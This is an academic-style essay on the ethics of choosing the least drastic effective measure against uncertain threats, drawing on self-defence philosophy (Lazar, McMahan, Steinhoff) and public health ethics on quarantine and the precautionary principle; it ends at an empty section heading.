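# Choosing the least drastic effective measure against an uncertain catastrophe

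## The argument and the terms it uses

People who face a grave threat sometimes have to choose between measures that are themselves harmful before they know whether the threat is real. One principle for such choices, familiar from the ethics of self-defence and public health, is to take the least drastic measure that works. A measure is drastic if it imposes large harms, restricts liberty heavily, affects many people or is hard to undo.

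Suppose several people in a town die within a few days, and doctors suspect a new and deadly infection. The authorities could do nothing, isolate the known cases, or seal the town. Isolating the known cases is mild for the town as a whole, because only a few sick people lose their freedom for a while. Sealing the town would stop anyone from entering or leaving, put healthy people out of work, and separate families on either side of the cordon. But there may be no infection, and the people who died may all have eaten the same bad food.

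Real authorities have faced a similar situation. *Quarantine, isolation and the duty of easy rescue in public health* (Giubilini, Douglas and colleagues, 2017) describes a case from the Ebola outbreak of 2014–15. Sierra Leone quarantined the whole village of Sella Kafta, a thousand people, for three weeks after one woman died. Soldiers and police enforced a curfew under which nobody could walk between houses.

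The preference for milder means also has a history in American constitutional law. In Shelton v. Tucker (1960), the Supreme Court struck down an Arkansas law that required every teacher to list, each year, every organisation they had belonged to or given money to in the previous five years. The Court agreed that the state had a strong interest in the fitness of its teachers, but according to vLex's *Least Restrictive Means Test*, it held that a court judging such a broad intrusion has to ask whether the state had "less drastic means for achieving the same basic purpose".

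### The argument in steps

1. A grave enough threat can justify a measure that would otherwise be wrong.
2. Only the harm that a measure can be expected to avert justifies the harm that it does.
3. Harm that buys no sufficient added protection is therefore unjustified.
4. The threat may be mistaken, and a drastic measure then costs more than a mild one and protects nobody.

So, among effective measures, one should choose the least drastic.

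Few people reject step 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) notes broad agreement, strict pacifists aside, that a person may harm a culpable attacker to save a life, although killing and harming are otherwise paradigm cases of wrongdoing. The town is a harder case because the people inside the cordon have attacked nobody, and most of them are probably well. Giubilini and colleagues treat coercion of this kind as *pro tanto* wrong, meaning wrong unless another consideration defeats the objection, and they think the expected benefit of stopping an outbreak can defeat it. The residents' innocence should still count, however. Philosophers of self-defence account for it with morally weighted harm, in which harm to a bystander has more weight than the same harm to an attacker.

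Step 2 limits what can justify a measure. Sealing the town might calm the neighbouring towns or make the mayor look decisive, but neither is a reason to lock people in. An "expected" benefit is the size of the benefit multiplied by its probability. Some measures also have benefits unrelated to the threat. Chisholm and Clarke, discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, favour "dual purpose" policies for this reason, such as climate measures that also relieve local environmental problems. The simplest way to include these benefits in the argument is to subtract them from the harm of the measure.

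Step 3 follows only if the test applies to each added harm, not only to the measure as a whole. Sealing the town might do far more good than harm compared with doing nothing. But if isolating the sick would have saved the same people, confining the other residents saved no additional lives, and they can fairly ask why it was done. Someone who judges measures only by their totals could reject this step, but could offer those residents little justification.

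These three steps would hold even if everyone knew that the infection was real. Doubt strengthens the case for a milder measure, because the residents of a sealed town suffer the full harm whether or not there is an infection, while the extra protection helps only if there is one. As the infection becomes less likely, the expected value of that protection falls, but the extra harm stays the same.

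The argument does not favour inaction in itself. Doing nothing is the mildest option, but it stops no infection, and the conclusion applies only to *effective* measures. Effectiveness here means both how likely a measure is to avert harm if the threat is real and how much of the harm it would avert. Doubt about the infection is therefore separate from doubt about the cordon. The authorities might be almost certain that the infection is real but have no idea whether a cordon would contain it.

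Harsher measures do not always work better. In the simulations of two neighbouring communities in *Mobility restrictions for the control of epidemics*, a *cordon sanitaire* (a line that nobody may cross) did not always reduce total infections, and under some conditions it seemed to do damage. Models of this kind simplify a good deal, but restrictions on movement can do damage in an obvious way. Quarantine, unlike isolation, confines people who may not be infected, and as Giubilini and colleagues point out, it often keeps them close to people who are. A measure backfires when it makes the feared disaster worse or causes another one.

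### Ways of being wrong, and ways of not knowing

If the authorities act when there is no infection, they have acted on a false alarm. If there is an infection and they don't act in time, it is a missed threat. Statisticians call the corresponding mistakes false positives and false negatives. Antivirus software can make either mistake, by blocking a harmless program or letting a malicious one through. Overreaction is a wider term than false alarm because it also covers doing more than necessary about a real threat. For example, the authorities overreact if they seal the town against a real infection when isolating the sick would have worked as well.

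Reducing false positives usually means accepting more false negatives, and vice versa. Scientists ordinarily guard against false positives, since a false claim accepted as knowledge distorts later work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers, including John and Peterson, think regulators should guard more against false negatives, because wrongly believing that a substance is safe can be disastrous. A town can put up with many false alarms if it isolates three people for a week at every suspicious death, but not if it seals itself off each time. So a policy of acting early, on thin evidence, is more practical with mild measures than with drastic ones.

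Decision theorists also use three ordinary words in a special sense to describe what the authorities know before they act. Under *risk*, the authorities know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. For example, the doctors have records of many such clusters of deaths and know how often the cause was a deadly infection. Under *uncertainty*, they know the possible outcomes but have no reliable probabilities for them. The doctors can list a new infection, an old one and bad food as possible causes, but cannot say how likely each is. Under *ignorance*, they do not even have the full list, and the cause may be something none of the doctors has thought of.

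Most real cases fall somewhere between these. People usually have a vague sense that one outcome is likelier than another, but no probability they would defend. This is a problem for step 2, because calculating an expected benefit requires a probability. In easy cases, measures can still be compared without one. If isolation would stop every infection on the doctors' list as surely as a cordon would, the authorities can prefer isolation without knowing how likely each infection is. They need those probabilities if isolation would stop only some of the infections.

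### Necessity and proportionality

The argument relies on two requirements. *Necessity* requires that no less harmful alternative would serve well enough, so testing for it means comparing a measure with other measures. *Proportionality* requires that the harm a measure averts justify the harm it does, which means comparing the measure with doing nothing.

A measure can be proportionate but unnecessary. Suppose the infection is real and deadly, and the cordon saves hundreds of people but causes a few weeks of hardship. The cordon is well worth it compared with doing nothing, but it is still unnecessary if isolating the known cases would have saved the same people. Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, makes the parallel point about a defender who saves ten lives with a shot that injures a bystander, when another shot would have saved the ten without injuring the bystander.

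A measure can also be necessary but disproportionate. Suppose the illness turns out to be viral gastroenteritis, which is unpleasant but soon over, and only compulsory isolation would stop it from spreading. Isolation is then necessary, but Giubilini and colleagues judge it disproportionate for such a mild disease, so the authorities should let the illness run its course.

This second case depends on the plain definition of necessity. Lazar later refines it by comparing a harmful option with every available alternative, including doing nothing where that is possible, so a disproportionate harm also fails the test of necessity. Keeping the two comparisons separate may still be useful in practice, because authorities who have chosen an unnecessary measure should look for a milder one, while those who have chosen a disproportionate measure may have to tolerate the threat.

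### Precaution

So far the argument has mostly been a case for restraint. The *precautionary principle* grew out of the opposite concern, that governments had waited too long to act. Regulators often disregarded possible harms because they lacked scientific proof. By the time researchers had established the link between asbestos and lung disease, for example, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. The precautionary principle is really a family of principles, which hold that scientific uncertainty about a serious threat does not justify inaction.

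The formulation of the precautionary principle that states most widely recognise is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, states facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to prevent it. Its legal force is unsettled. According to IISD's *The Precautionary Principle*, some governments prefer to speak of a precautionary "approach", which carries less legal weight than a "principle", and courts have mentioned the idea but have been careful not to base decisions on it.

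A stronger version came out of a January 1998 meeting at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened the meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators. Their statement, in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), applies whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", whether or not the harm is serious or irreversible. It says that "precautionary measures should be taken" even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The proponent of the activity, rather than the public, bears the burden of proof. The process must be open and democratic, and must examine "the full range of alternatives, including no action".

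The Wingspread text is stronger because it calls for measures, while the Rio text only removes an excuse for delay. Both are compatible with the argument above about mild and drastic measures, but neither contains it. Rio's "cost-effective" comes closest. Applied to the town, the Rio wording means that the authorities may not put off isolating the sick merely because the laboratory has yet to confirm an infection, but they could not use it to defend a cordon that costs far more and protects no better. The Wingspread participants set no such limit on cost, but they required decision-makers to lay out the alternatives, which is necessary for picking the least drastic effective measure. Neither group gave a rule for picking. The philosopher Daniel Steel later made choosing the least costly precaution part of his version of the principle.

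Early action against COVID-19 shows why such a rule matters. IISD observes that, in some cases, governments that imposed travel restrictions, lockdowns and quarantines early in 2020, without scientific certainty, saw fewer serious cases and deaths than governments that did not take the same precautions. This is some evidence that acting early was worth it, but it doesn't show whether milder early measures would have worked as well.

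### Where the argument is open to dispute

The conclusion is close to a truism when the measures work equally well. Allen and Selgelid (2017), in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*, call it self-evident that, other things being equal, the least infringing of several equally effective interventions is morally the best. But real alternatives are seldom equally effective. Allen and Selgelid imagine an education campaign that yields 10 units of benefit for 1 unit of cost, and a quarantine that yields 20 for 10. The campaign has a much better ratio of benefit to cost, but the quarantine does twice as much good. A rule that covers only equally effective measures can't be used to choose between them.

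Such a rule also doesn't help when nobody knows whether the milder measure works as well. Resnik argued that bans on trans fats might be unnecessary, since education and labelling could turn out to be just as effective. Wilson and Dawson replied that people would very probably die while governments waited to find out. Allen and Selgelid distinguish the infringement a measure causes from the benefits lost by not using it. They also doubt that advocates of the harsher policy should always carry the burden of proof. Anyone who says that a milder policy *might* work as well owes some evidence too, or the mere possibility of a gentler option could delay a useful measure indefinitely. That seems right, and it means that "choose the least drastic effective measure" cannot be the whole rule, which must also specify how much extra protection justifies how much extra harm.

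"Drastic" is also complicated, because its definition combines the size of the harm, the loss of liberty, the number of people affected and the difficulty of undoing the measure, and these need not rise together. Byskov (2019), in *Qualitative and quantitative interpretations of the least restrictive means*, adapts the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' "intervention ladder" to infectious disease. Compulsory isolation of patients is on the most restrictive rung because it eliminates choice, and limiting access to public spaces is one rung below. Ranking the two by the number of people affected would often reverse the order. Isolating the sick looked like the obviously mild option in the town, but it is not mild for the sick.

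Suppose that the infection, if it exists, would kill everyone in the town and most people elsewhere, and that a cordon is only slightly more likely than isolation to stop it. With so much to lose, a slight improvement may justify almost any harm the cordon does. The requirement of "sufficient added protection" would then exclude almost no measure, and the authorities should take the most effective one they have, however harsh. Aldred goes further, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his view: some outcomes are so bad that potential gains cannot outweigh them. If the infection is one of these, the ordinary losses of a sealed town could never outweigh the need to guard against it. It would still be unclear which measure does that best, since a cordon can backfire if frightened residents slip out before it closes and carry the infection with them.

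## Trading effectiveness against harm in self-defence

Philosophers of self-defence have worked out in some detail how much extra harm a defender may do by choosing a more reliable measure. Their cases are artificial, usually with one attacker and one defender, but this simplicity lets them change one fact at a time and see whether the verdict changes. The most thorough analysis is Seth Lazar's *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*. He starts from a rule that almost anyone would accept and revises it each time he finds a counterexample.

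### Whose harm counts, and on what evidence

Under the simple rule, a defender may do no more harm to an attacker than it takes to stop the attack. If breaking the attacker's leg would save the defender's life, he may not kill her.

This rule counts only what the attacker suffers. Suppose a shot to the arm and a shot to the leg would stop her equally well and hurt her equally, but the shot to the leg might also hit a bystander. The defender should aim at the arm, but the rule gives him no reason to, so Lazar counts harm to everyone.

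The defender can't count all harm equally, though. Suppose the arm wound would be worse for the attacker than the leg wound and the bystander's injury combined. A defender who added up the harm would shoot at the leg, injuring a bystander to spare the attacker. Lazar thinks this is clearly wrong, because the bystander has nothing to do with the attack. The defender should therefore minimise morally weighted harm.

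Neither Lazar nor anyone else offers a table of weights. Jeff McMahan independently reached a similar view in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, and two of his cases suggest that a bystander's interests weigh much more than an attacker's, but not infinitely more. A victim should break a murderous attacker's arm rather than an innocent bystander's finger, but she should give a bystander a painful bruise rather than kill the attacker.

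The next repair is to judge necessity by the defender's evidence. In one of Lazar's examples, a button hidden under the defender's desk would raise an impenetrable barrier between him and the attacker. He doesn't know about the button, and nobody could expect him to, so he shoots her dead. The killing was necessary given his evidence, though not given all the facts. Lazar goes by the evidence because a standard based on all the facts would forbid almost all lethal self-defence. There is nearly always some way to disable an attacker without killing her, such as a bullet in exactly the right place, if only the defender knew how. Going by the evidence can also count against a defender. Someone who throws a grenade into a crowded spot when he could have fired one careful shot fails the test, even if by luck the grenade kills nobody.

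The same standard seems right for the authorities in the town with the unexplained deaths. They can't use a treatment nobody has discovered. But they must do more to meet the standard than a man with a gun pointed at him, who has a few seconds to decide. The authorities have days and a laboratory, so they should be looking for options they don't yet know about, like the hidden button. Lazar leaves open when evidence counts as "available", which matters a lot for public decisions.

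### When the milder option is less likely to work

So far the options have all stopped the attack equally well. In Lazar's central case they don't. The defender can disarm the attacker, which would break one of her ribs and has a 0.5 chance of saving his life, or he can shoot her dead, which has a 0.9 chance. (Nobody in a real fight has such numbers. They are there to make the structure visible.)

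The rule as it stands requires him to disarm her, since disarming *could* avert the threat and does less harm. This is hard to believe, because the rule would require the same if disarming had only a 0.1 chance of working, and the defender's survival would then count for almost nothing.

An obvious fix is to count an option as effective if its chance of success meets some threshold, and to require the defender to take the mildest effective option. Most people probably mean something like this by "the least drastic effective measure". At a threshold of 0.8, only shooting is effective, but at 0.4 disarming her is too, so he must do that instead. Whether the attacker lives therefore depends on which threshold we choose, and nothing in the case favours one over the other.

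Lazar tries to remove the arbitrariness by using proportionality to set the chance of survival that a milder means must match. The defender may seek the best chance of survival possible without doing disproportionate harm, and must then use the mildest means that offers at least that chance. Killing a murderous attacker for a 0.9 chance of survival is proportionate, and nothing milder offers as good a chance, so the defender may shoot. That seems reasonable when disarming the attacker offers only a 0.5 chance of survival.

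If the chance of success from disarming rose to 0.85, shooting would still offer the better chance, so the defender would still be allowed to shoot. He would gain only an extra 0.05 chance of survival by killing the attacker instead of breaking her rib, and Lazar finds it implausible that her life should count for so little. Requiring a fixed chance of success of at least 0.9 has the same result, because disarming falls just short and is ruled out.

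Lazar makes the case harder by adding a bystander, whom the attacker will use as a shield if the defender shoots. The defender is now protecting another person as well as himself, so shooting is still proportionate despite the danger to the bystander, and he may shoot however small the advantage. A rule could require him to use the less harmful option when its chance of success is "similar", rather than only when it is equal. The law of armed conflict has a rule like this, which requires forces to choose, among targets of similar military value, the one least dangerous to civilians. But someone must then decide what counts as similar. If a gap of 0.05 counts and a gap of 0.06 does not, the defender may still endanger the bystander for an advantage of only 0.06.

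Lazar therefore abandons cut-offs. Under his final definition, a harmful option is necessary if and only if a reasonable person with the available evidence would judge that, compared with each milder option, its extra protection justifies its extra harm. The harm is morally weighted, and both harm and protection are matters of risk. The definition doesn't settle how these comparisons come out. In the original case, the defender still has to judge whether an extra 0.4 chance of survival justifies killing the attacker rather than breaking her rib, and in the altered case, whether an extra 0.05 does. If disarming her were just as reliable as killing her but would leave him with a broken arm, he would have to judge whether saving his arm justifies killing her.

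Lazar illustrates the comparison by giving each option a pair of numbers, first the morally weighted harm it inflicts and then the harm it averts.

| Milder option | Harsher option | Extra harm inflicted | Extra harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| [10, 10] | [11, 10] | 1 | 0 |
| [10, 10] | [15, 14] | 5 | 4 |

With [11, 10], the extra unit of harm achieves nothing, and even the simple rule excludes it. With [15, 14], the harsher option is more effective, but it inflicts five more units of harm to avert four more. Lazar rejects it, again because one unit of the extra harm serves no purpose. It would have passed if it had averted 15.

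[15, 14] is not an ideal illustration of necessity, because an option that does more harm than it averts is also disproportionate. Pairs such as [10, 30] and [15, 34] separate the two requirements better. The harsher option averts more than twice the harm it does, so it is much better than doing nothing. It is still unnecessary, because it does five more units of harm than the milder option and averts only four more.

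Despite its name, the necessity test can allow several options at once. Lazar imagines a defender who can shoot his attacker, behead her with a samurai sword, disarm her but break her arm in the process, or do nothing and die. Beheading and disarming are equally likely to work, but less likely than shooting. Beheading is unnecessary, since it kills her and protects him no better than disarming. Shooting is necessary if its greater reliability justifies her death, as Lazar supposes it does. Disarming is necessary too, because a broken arm is a small harm to inflict for a fair chance of saving a life. The defender may therefore shoot, or he may disarm her if he is especially reluctant to kill.

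So the argument about drastic measures may allow more than one right choice. But officials may not have the defender's freedom to pick the milder option, because he risks only his own life and they risk other people's. McMahan considers a victim who can either kill her would-be murderer or incapacitate him in a way that still lets him break both her legs. He thinks she may choose either, if killing would be proportionate to save her legs. But he suspects that a rescuer with a duty to defend her may not choose the gentler option when killing would be no worse for the rescuer. If he is right, officials who have a justified harsher measure available may sometimes be obliged to use it.

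### McMahan's trade-off

McMahan starts from a different version of the traditional rule, in which a defender must choose the least harmful of the options *most likely* to succeed. Under this version, a less reliable option can never be the necessary one. He gives three counterexamples, and the third is the most instructive because all its options are proportionate.

Ten culpable attackers are about to kill 100 innocent people. A third party can kill all ten attackers, which has a 99 percent chance of saving all 100. Or he can kill one attacker in a way that is certain to save all 100 but also kills two bystanders. The second plan kills three people instead of ten, but McMahan thinks the third party must kill the ten attackers and accept the 1 percent risk.

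Simple arithmetic, which is not McMahan's, shows the weights this verdict requires if the aim is to minimise harm. If failure means that all 100 victims die, a 1 percent chance of failure means one death on average. Killing the attackers therefore results in the deaths of ten attackers and, on average, one victim, while the certain plan kills one attacker and two bystanders. If a bystander's death counts the same as a victim's, McMahan's choice does less weighted harm only if an attacker's life counts for less than a ninth of a victim's. If killing a bystander is twice as bad as failing to save a victim, that threshold rises to a third. Many people would accept weights like these for would-be mass murderers.

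Underwood (2019), in *Moral Reasoning and Action in War*, considers a version of the case in which the ten threateners are responsible for the danger but not culpable. He still finds it clear that the defender should kill all ten and spare the bystanders, even though he says the certain plan would now do less morally weighted harm. He concludes that the trade-off must include something besides weighted harm and the chance of success. This seems too quick, because a heavy enough weight on killing bystanders would produce the same verdict. Without such a weight, it isn't obvious why nine more blameless people should die.

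McMahan's own proposal is the *trade-off interpretation*, which holds that the necessary option is the one with the morally best balance between the harm it prevents and the harm it causes. Lazar's test instead rules out options with a bad balance, so several options may pass it.

McMahan turns the question of necessity into one of proportionality. Suppose a victim can either kill her would-be murderer or incapacitate him, but incapacitating him would leave her with a painful bruise. Nobody thinks she must let him kill her, so she can treat incapacitating him as the baseline. Compared with that, killing him would save her only from a bruise, which is disproportionate even when the attacker is murderous. When there are more than two options, she starts with the least harmful, compares it with the others one at a time, and switches whenever another is better.

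The town council could use this method by treating isolation of the sick as already decided and asking whether a cordon would prevent enough further infections to justify the harm of sealing the town.

McMahan concedes that the method faces a "powerful objection", which he traces to the philosopher Larry Temkin. Option A may be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C, because some consideration may matter only when A and C are compared directly. Suppose C is the mildest option and A the harshest. The method starts with C, replaces it with B, then replaces B with A. It never compares A with C, so it may choose A even if C is better. McMahan replies that other ways of ranking defensive options may face the same problem, though he would prefer a method that avoided it.

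Lazar's definition works better in this example because it requires comparing each option with every milder one. A fails when compared with C, leaving B and C. So if the council reaches a cordon through a series of small steps, each sensible on its own, it should still compare the cordon with the measure it started from.

### Does a defender owe an attacker any extra risk?

Lazar's case against thresholds depends on the claim that 0.05 is too little to kill for. Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, disagrees. He accepts that necessity does not require literally the mildest means. In his example, a cowboy shoots a hired killer who has crept up behind him. It later emerges that the killer had a rare condition and would have fled in panic if anyone had said "Boo". Steinhoff holds, as Lazar would, that the cowboy was justified in shooting because he could not have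 known this.

Steinhoff and Lazar disagree about risk. Steinhoff follows German law, under which a defender must choose the mildest of the most effective means, but need not consider a milder one that is even slightly less reliable. The defender may accept extra danger to spare the attacker, but has no duty to. On this view, shooting the attacker is permissible even if disarming her has a 0.85 chance of success, as long as shooting is more reliable. Steinhoff objects that Lazar calls this result implausible without explaining why.

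He supports his view with an imaginary attack in which the defender is practically certain to survive if he kills the attacker, and has a 99 percent chance if he uses a taser. If defenders must use the taser, one innocent person will die for every 100 such attacks. But many philosophers, including Lazar, think that one innocent person may kill any number of culpable attackers if that is the only way to stay alive. If 100 attackers may be killed to save one innocent life, it seems that one attacker may be killed to remove a 1 percent risk to that life. This is a strong reply to anyone who holds that the number of attackers makes no difference. Lazar's side could consistently answer, though the position may be unpopular, that the number does matter and that even the lives of would-be murderers eventually add up to more than one innocent life.

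Steinhoff also objects that Lazar's definition refers to what a reasonable person would judge *justified*. Reasonable people often disagree about moral questions, so a court would struggle to apply the definition. The German rule is easier to apply because it depends mostly on which means would work best and which of those is mildest. This is a disadvantage of Lazar's approach, but a rule that is easier to apply can still give the wrong answer.

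Steinhoff justifies the necessity condition partly as a precaution that protects innocent people from mistaken defenders, so his reasoning is especially relevant to uncertain threats. He thinks a culpable attacker has no standing to complain about unnecessary violence. If Frank tries to kill you because he dislikes your nose, and you shoot him when a taser would have stopped him, you have not violated his rights. But you have still acted wrongly, because you might have misread the situation. The attacker could have been someone like Mary, who is hallucinating because a villain has drugged her, and nobody can be absolutely certain which of the two they are facing.

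This reason is in some tension with the rule he bases on it. People like Mary would be safer still if defenders had to accept slightly more risk as well as avoid pointless violence. Steinhoff answers that the defender is innocent too, and that fairness limits how much he must risk for others. Steinhoff himself would not give up an arm to spare a hundred innocent attackers.

However, Steinhoff's permissive rule covers only harm to attackers, and he leaves harm to bystanders to a separate justification. German law requires people to accept some damage to their property when that is the only way to save someone's life, but not to give up their own lives or accept severe damage to their health, even to save many others. Defenders of drastic public measures can't rely on Steinhoff's rule unless the people they want to burden are attackers.

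### From an attacker to a town

Most of the people inside a cordon are in the position of bystanders, who have much stronger protection than people who are liable to harm. McMahan, in *Proportionate Defense*, points out that a person may sometimes be liable to more harm than he was about to inflict. A victim may kill a torturer to stop the torture, for example, even if death is worse. Harming someone who is not liable requires a lesser-evil justification, and for that the harm averted must be *substantially* greater than the harm done. If a measure does five more units of harm to healthy residents, averting six more units is not enough to justify it.

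But some of the residents are not bystanders in the full sense. The sick endanger others through no fault of their own, which makes them more like Mary. The measure may also protect some of the people it burdens, and Underwood suggests that harm to people counts for less if they stand to benefit from the defence. If so, a stay-at-home order, which protects much the same people as it confines, would be easier to justify than a cordon that confines one town mainly to protect its neighbours.

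Sometimes someone is responsible for the threat. In one of Underwood's cases, two hooligans attack the same victim. One would paralyse him and the other would break his ankles, and stopping either attack would stop both. A defender can break the first hooligan's legs or the second one's ankles. Underwood thinks she should break the legs, although that is the greater injury, because the first hooligan was threatening far worse harm. Suppose the deaths in the town came from a carelessly run chemical plant. Closing it might harm its owners more than moving the neighbours out would harm the neighbours, but it could still do less morally weighted harm.

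Drastic measures are easier to justify when more people are in danger, whereas the innocence of the people burdened makes them harder to justify. Lazar notes that when ten lives are at stake instead of one, any improvement in the chance of success counts for more. An extra 0.05 chance of success saves a twentieth of a life on average if one person would otherwise die, and 500 lives if 10,000 would. So a cordon that would be unnecessary to protect a hamlet might be necessary to protect a country, even if it is no more likely to work. Giving bystanders extra weight raises the number of lives needed to justify the cordon, but as long as that weight is finite, some number will be enough. But large threats often call for measures that burden large populations, in which case the extra harm grows along with the extra protection.

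All of this assumes that the attacker is real. In most of the examples above she is also about to strike, so the defender can't wait and see. Lazar argues that the necessity requirement becomes stricter when the threat is in doubt, because the protection is worth less and harm to the target, who may not be an attacker, weighs more. The defender must then accept milder options that are less likely to work. In an extreme case he may have to surrender or use nonviolent means, even if they are very unlikely to succeed.

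Lazar applies this to soldiers, who are a better model for public officials than a lone defender is. Soldiers seldom know firsthand whether their country faces an unjust threat, they often endanger civilians, and killing any one enemy may contribute little to victory. Lazar thinks soldiers could hardly ever meet the standard for individual self-defence, and he prefers a more permissive standard for war. According to Lazar, McMahan thinks the same principles hold at every scale and are merely harder to apply in war.

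Lazar adopts his more permissive standard because he is confident that killing in war is justified more often than the stricter standard would allow. Few people are equally confident that governments should seal towns, so his reason gives less support for applying the permissive standard to measures against catastrophes. If the standard for self-defence rules out most drastic measures against doubtful threats, that might be the correct result.

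Governments also have to consider what others could do. Lazar describes three defenders who, acting alone, can each survive only by killing an attacker, but who could together subdue all three attackers without killing anyone. Each killing may be necessary for the person who does it, since he can't carry out the joint plan by himself, but the three killings are unnecessary when judged as the act of a group. *Necessity and Other-Defence* goes further and argues that if one person can stop an attack only by inflicting at least five units of harm, and another is able and willing to stop it by inflicting three, then the five units are unnecessary, whoever would inflict them. A victim who can't know that a rescuer will come may still defend himself with the means he has.

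Suppose the town's neighbours close every road into it because they don't trust its officials to isolate the sick. If the officials were about to isolate them, the closures were unnecessary given all the facts. Whether the closures were unnecessary given the neighbours' evidence depends on what the neighbours could have found out, and they may only have needed to ask the officials.

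## What makes one measure more drastic than another

Officials can't choose the least drastic effective measure unless they can rank measures from mild to drastic. Lazar took such a ranking for granted, since each option's pair of numbers included a single figure for harm. In practice, how drastic a measure is depends on at least six things: how badly it hurts each person, how many people it affects, how far it relies on coercion, who bears the burden, how long it lasts, and how hard it is to undo.

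These factors can conflict. Suppose the town with the unexplained deaths has 20,000 residents. The council could confine ten people who nursed the victims to a guarded building for three weeks, or close every café and bar for the same three weeks. The quarantine is far harsher for each person it affects, but closing the cafés and bars affects 2,000 times as many people.

Multiplying severity by the number of people affected gives a single figure, but it may not correctly measure how drastic a measure is. If a day without cafés is a thousandth as bad as a day in the locked building, closing them does as much harm as locking up 20 people, which makes it twice as drastic as quarantining ten. Most people would probably still call the quarantine more drastic, because ten people lose almost all their freedom and nobody else in the town loses much. But the number of people must matter too, or locking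 up a thousand would be no more drastic than locking up ten.

Savulescu (2023), in *Ethics of Selective Restriction of Liberty in a Pandemic*, judges a measure by both its total effect on the population and its burden on each individual. The total effect alone could justify John Harris's "survival lottery", in which the government kills a randomly chosen healthy person so that their organs can save up to eight others. To rule out such sacrifices, Savulescu limits each person's burden to what the duty of easy rescue requires. Under this duty, people should prevent great harm to others when the burden on themselves is small, as in Peter Singer's example of a passer-by who muddies his clothes to pull a drowning child out of a pond. Closing the cafés is an easy rescue, but three weeks in a locked building probably isn't. However, the limit depends on the size of the threat. Savulescu accepts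 heavier restrictions on people who pose a higher risk to others, and he thinks much heavier ones would have been justified if COVID-19 had been as lethal as Ebola.

Coercion is hard to judge from the type of measure. A ban usually restricts people more than a tax does, but Allen and Selgelid imagine a tax of 1,000,000 percent on sugary drinks, which would raise the price of one drink to $30,000 and amount to a ban. A fine for missing a medical check-up may leave a poor person no real choice but to attend, while a rich person is still free to skip the appointment.

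Two measures can confine the same number of people just as strictly and still differ in who bears the burden. In San Francisco in 1900, after a suspected plague death in Chinatown, the authorities evacuated the white residents and blockaded the Chinese residents inside the district, although ethnicity had no bearing on the spread of plague. Savulescu contrasts this with the Australian state of Victoria, which had much harsher COVID-19 rules than the rest of the country because the virus was more common there, so people living there were more likely to spread it.

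A brief measure can also be harder to reverse than a long one. Forcibly vaccinating someone takes a few minutes and can't be undone, while a café closed for months can reopen. But some of the harm may remain after a measure ends, as when children never catch up on the schooling they missed. Reversible measures have a further advantage when the threat is uncertain, because officials can stop them if they turn out to be wrong about it.

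### Which freedoms count

Measures are hard to rank even when liberty is the only concern. Many public health ethicists say that officials should use the *least restrictive means*, which Byskov says can be interpreted in two ways. On the quantitative interpretation, the least restrictive measure leaves people the most options. Suppose one order bars an infected man from work, and another bars him from work and from visiting friends. The first is less restrictive, which seems obviously right, because the second takes away everything the first does and more.

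Counting lost options works less well when measures take away different things. Losing the ability to care for your children counts as one lost option, the same as losing the choice between two equally good brands of washing liquid. Byskov prefers the qualitative interpretation, on which a measure's restrictiveness depends on whether it blocks especially valuable freedoms, such as access to healthcare, food and housing. He draws on the capability approach, associated with the economist Amartya Sen, which judges people's well-being by what they are really able to do and be. On this view, isolation is more restrictive for a disabled person who relies on relatives for care than for someone who can look after herself.

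The interpretations also differ on subsidies for vaccination. The Nuffield ladder ranks a subsidy as a greater interference with choice than giving information. But Byskov counts it as adding to the freedom of people who couldn't otherwise afford the vaccine, because they gain an option.

The qualitative interpretation is closer to what most people mean by "drastic". But someone must decide which freedoms are valuable, and officials may be tempted to rate highly only the freedoms they would miss themselves. Byskov suggests that buying sugary drinks is not a valuable choice in itself, so banning them in public institutions might not be very restrictive, but people who enjoy these drinks may disagree.

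### Five conditions

Some ethicists consider more than liberty. Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Ethics*, proposed five conditions for policies that infringe any general moral consideration, including privacy and the fair distribution of burdens:

1. *Effectiveness*: the policy will probably protect public health.
2. *Proportionality*: its probable benefits outweigh the moral considerations it infringes.
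3. *Necessity*: no less morally troubling policy would achieve the same goal.
4. *Least infringement*: officials keep the infringement as small as they can.
5. *Public justification*: officials explain and justify the infringement to the people it affects and to the general public.

The third condition is the necessity requirement. Childress and colleagues apply it to tuberculosis patients who might not finish their treatment, and say the authorities should not detain them if paying them to finish would work equally well.

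Allen and Selgelid argue that the fourth condition, least infringement, merely repeats the third, necessity. If no equally effective policy infringes less, officials have already made the infringement as small as they can. A milder kind of policy can be the worse choice, which counts against the reply that officials should use necessity to choose the mildest kind, such as a tax instead of a ban, and then use least infringement to choose the mildest degree, such as a low tax instead of a high one. Allen and Selgelid compare a 20 percent tax on large sugary drinks, charged only in poor areas, with an equally effective nationwide ban. The tax is arguably worse because it burdens people who are already badly off. This seems right, and it means officials have to compare particular policies in detail.

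A more serious objection is that the condition might permit only one policy at a time. During an outbreak, quarantine slows the spread and extra medicine helps people who are already ill. Both protect public health, so if officials may use only the least infringing policy that serves this goal, they must leave one out, even if using both would save more people. Allen and Selgelid would therefore apply the condition only to the choice of one measure for one specific goal. Officials would then compare quarantine with other ways of slowing the spread, and could still provide the extra medicine.

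Their solution works when either measure would fully achieve the goal, because adding the other would then achieve nothing more. But many measures only partly achieve their goal. If masks and isolation would each halve infections, and they work independently, using both would cut infections by three quarters. So there may be good reason to use both, even though they have the same specific goal and are equally effective. It seems better to treat the combination as a separate option and ask whether its extra protection justifies its extra harm, as Lazar does when he compares a harsher defence with a milder one.

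Allen and Selgelid also suggest replacing pass-or-fail conditions with degrees. A policy would be more acceptable the better it did on each condition, and doing well on one could make up for doing badly on another. Officials could then consider how confident they are that a measure would do little harm, instead of having to establish whether it is the least infringing. But a large enough benefit might then compensate for avoidable harm, which the necessity condition is supposed to prevent.

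### When the stricter measure works better

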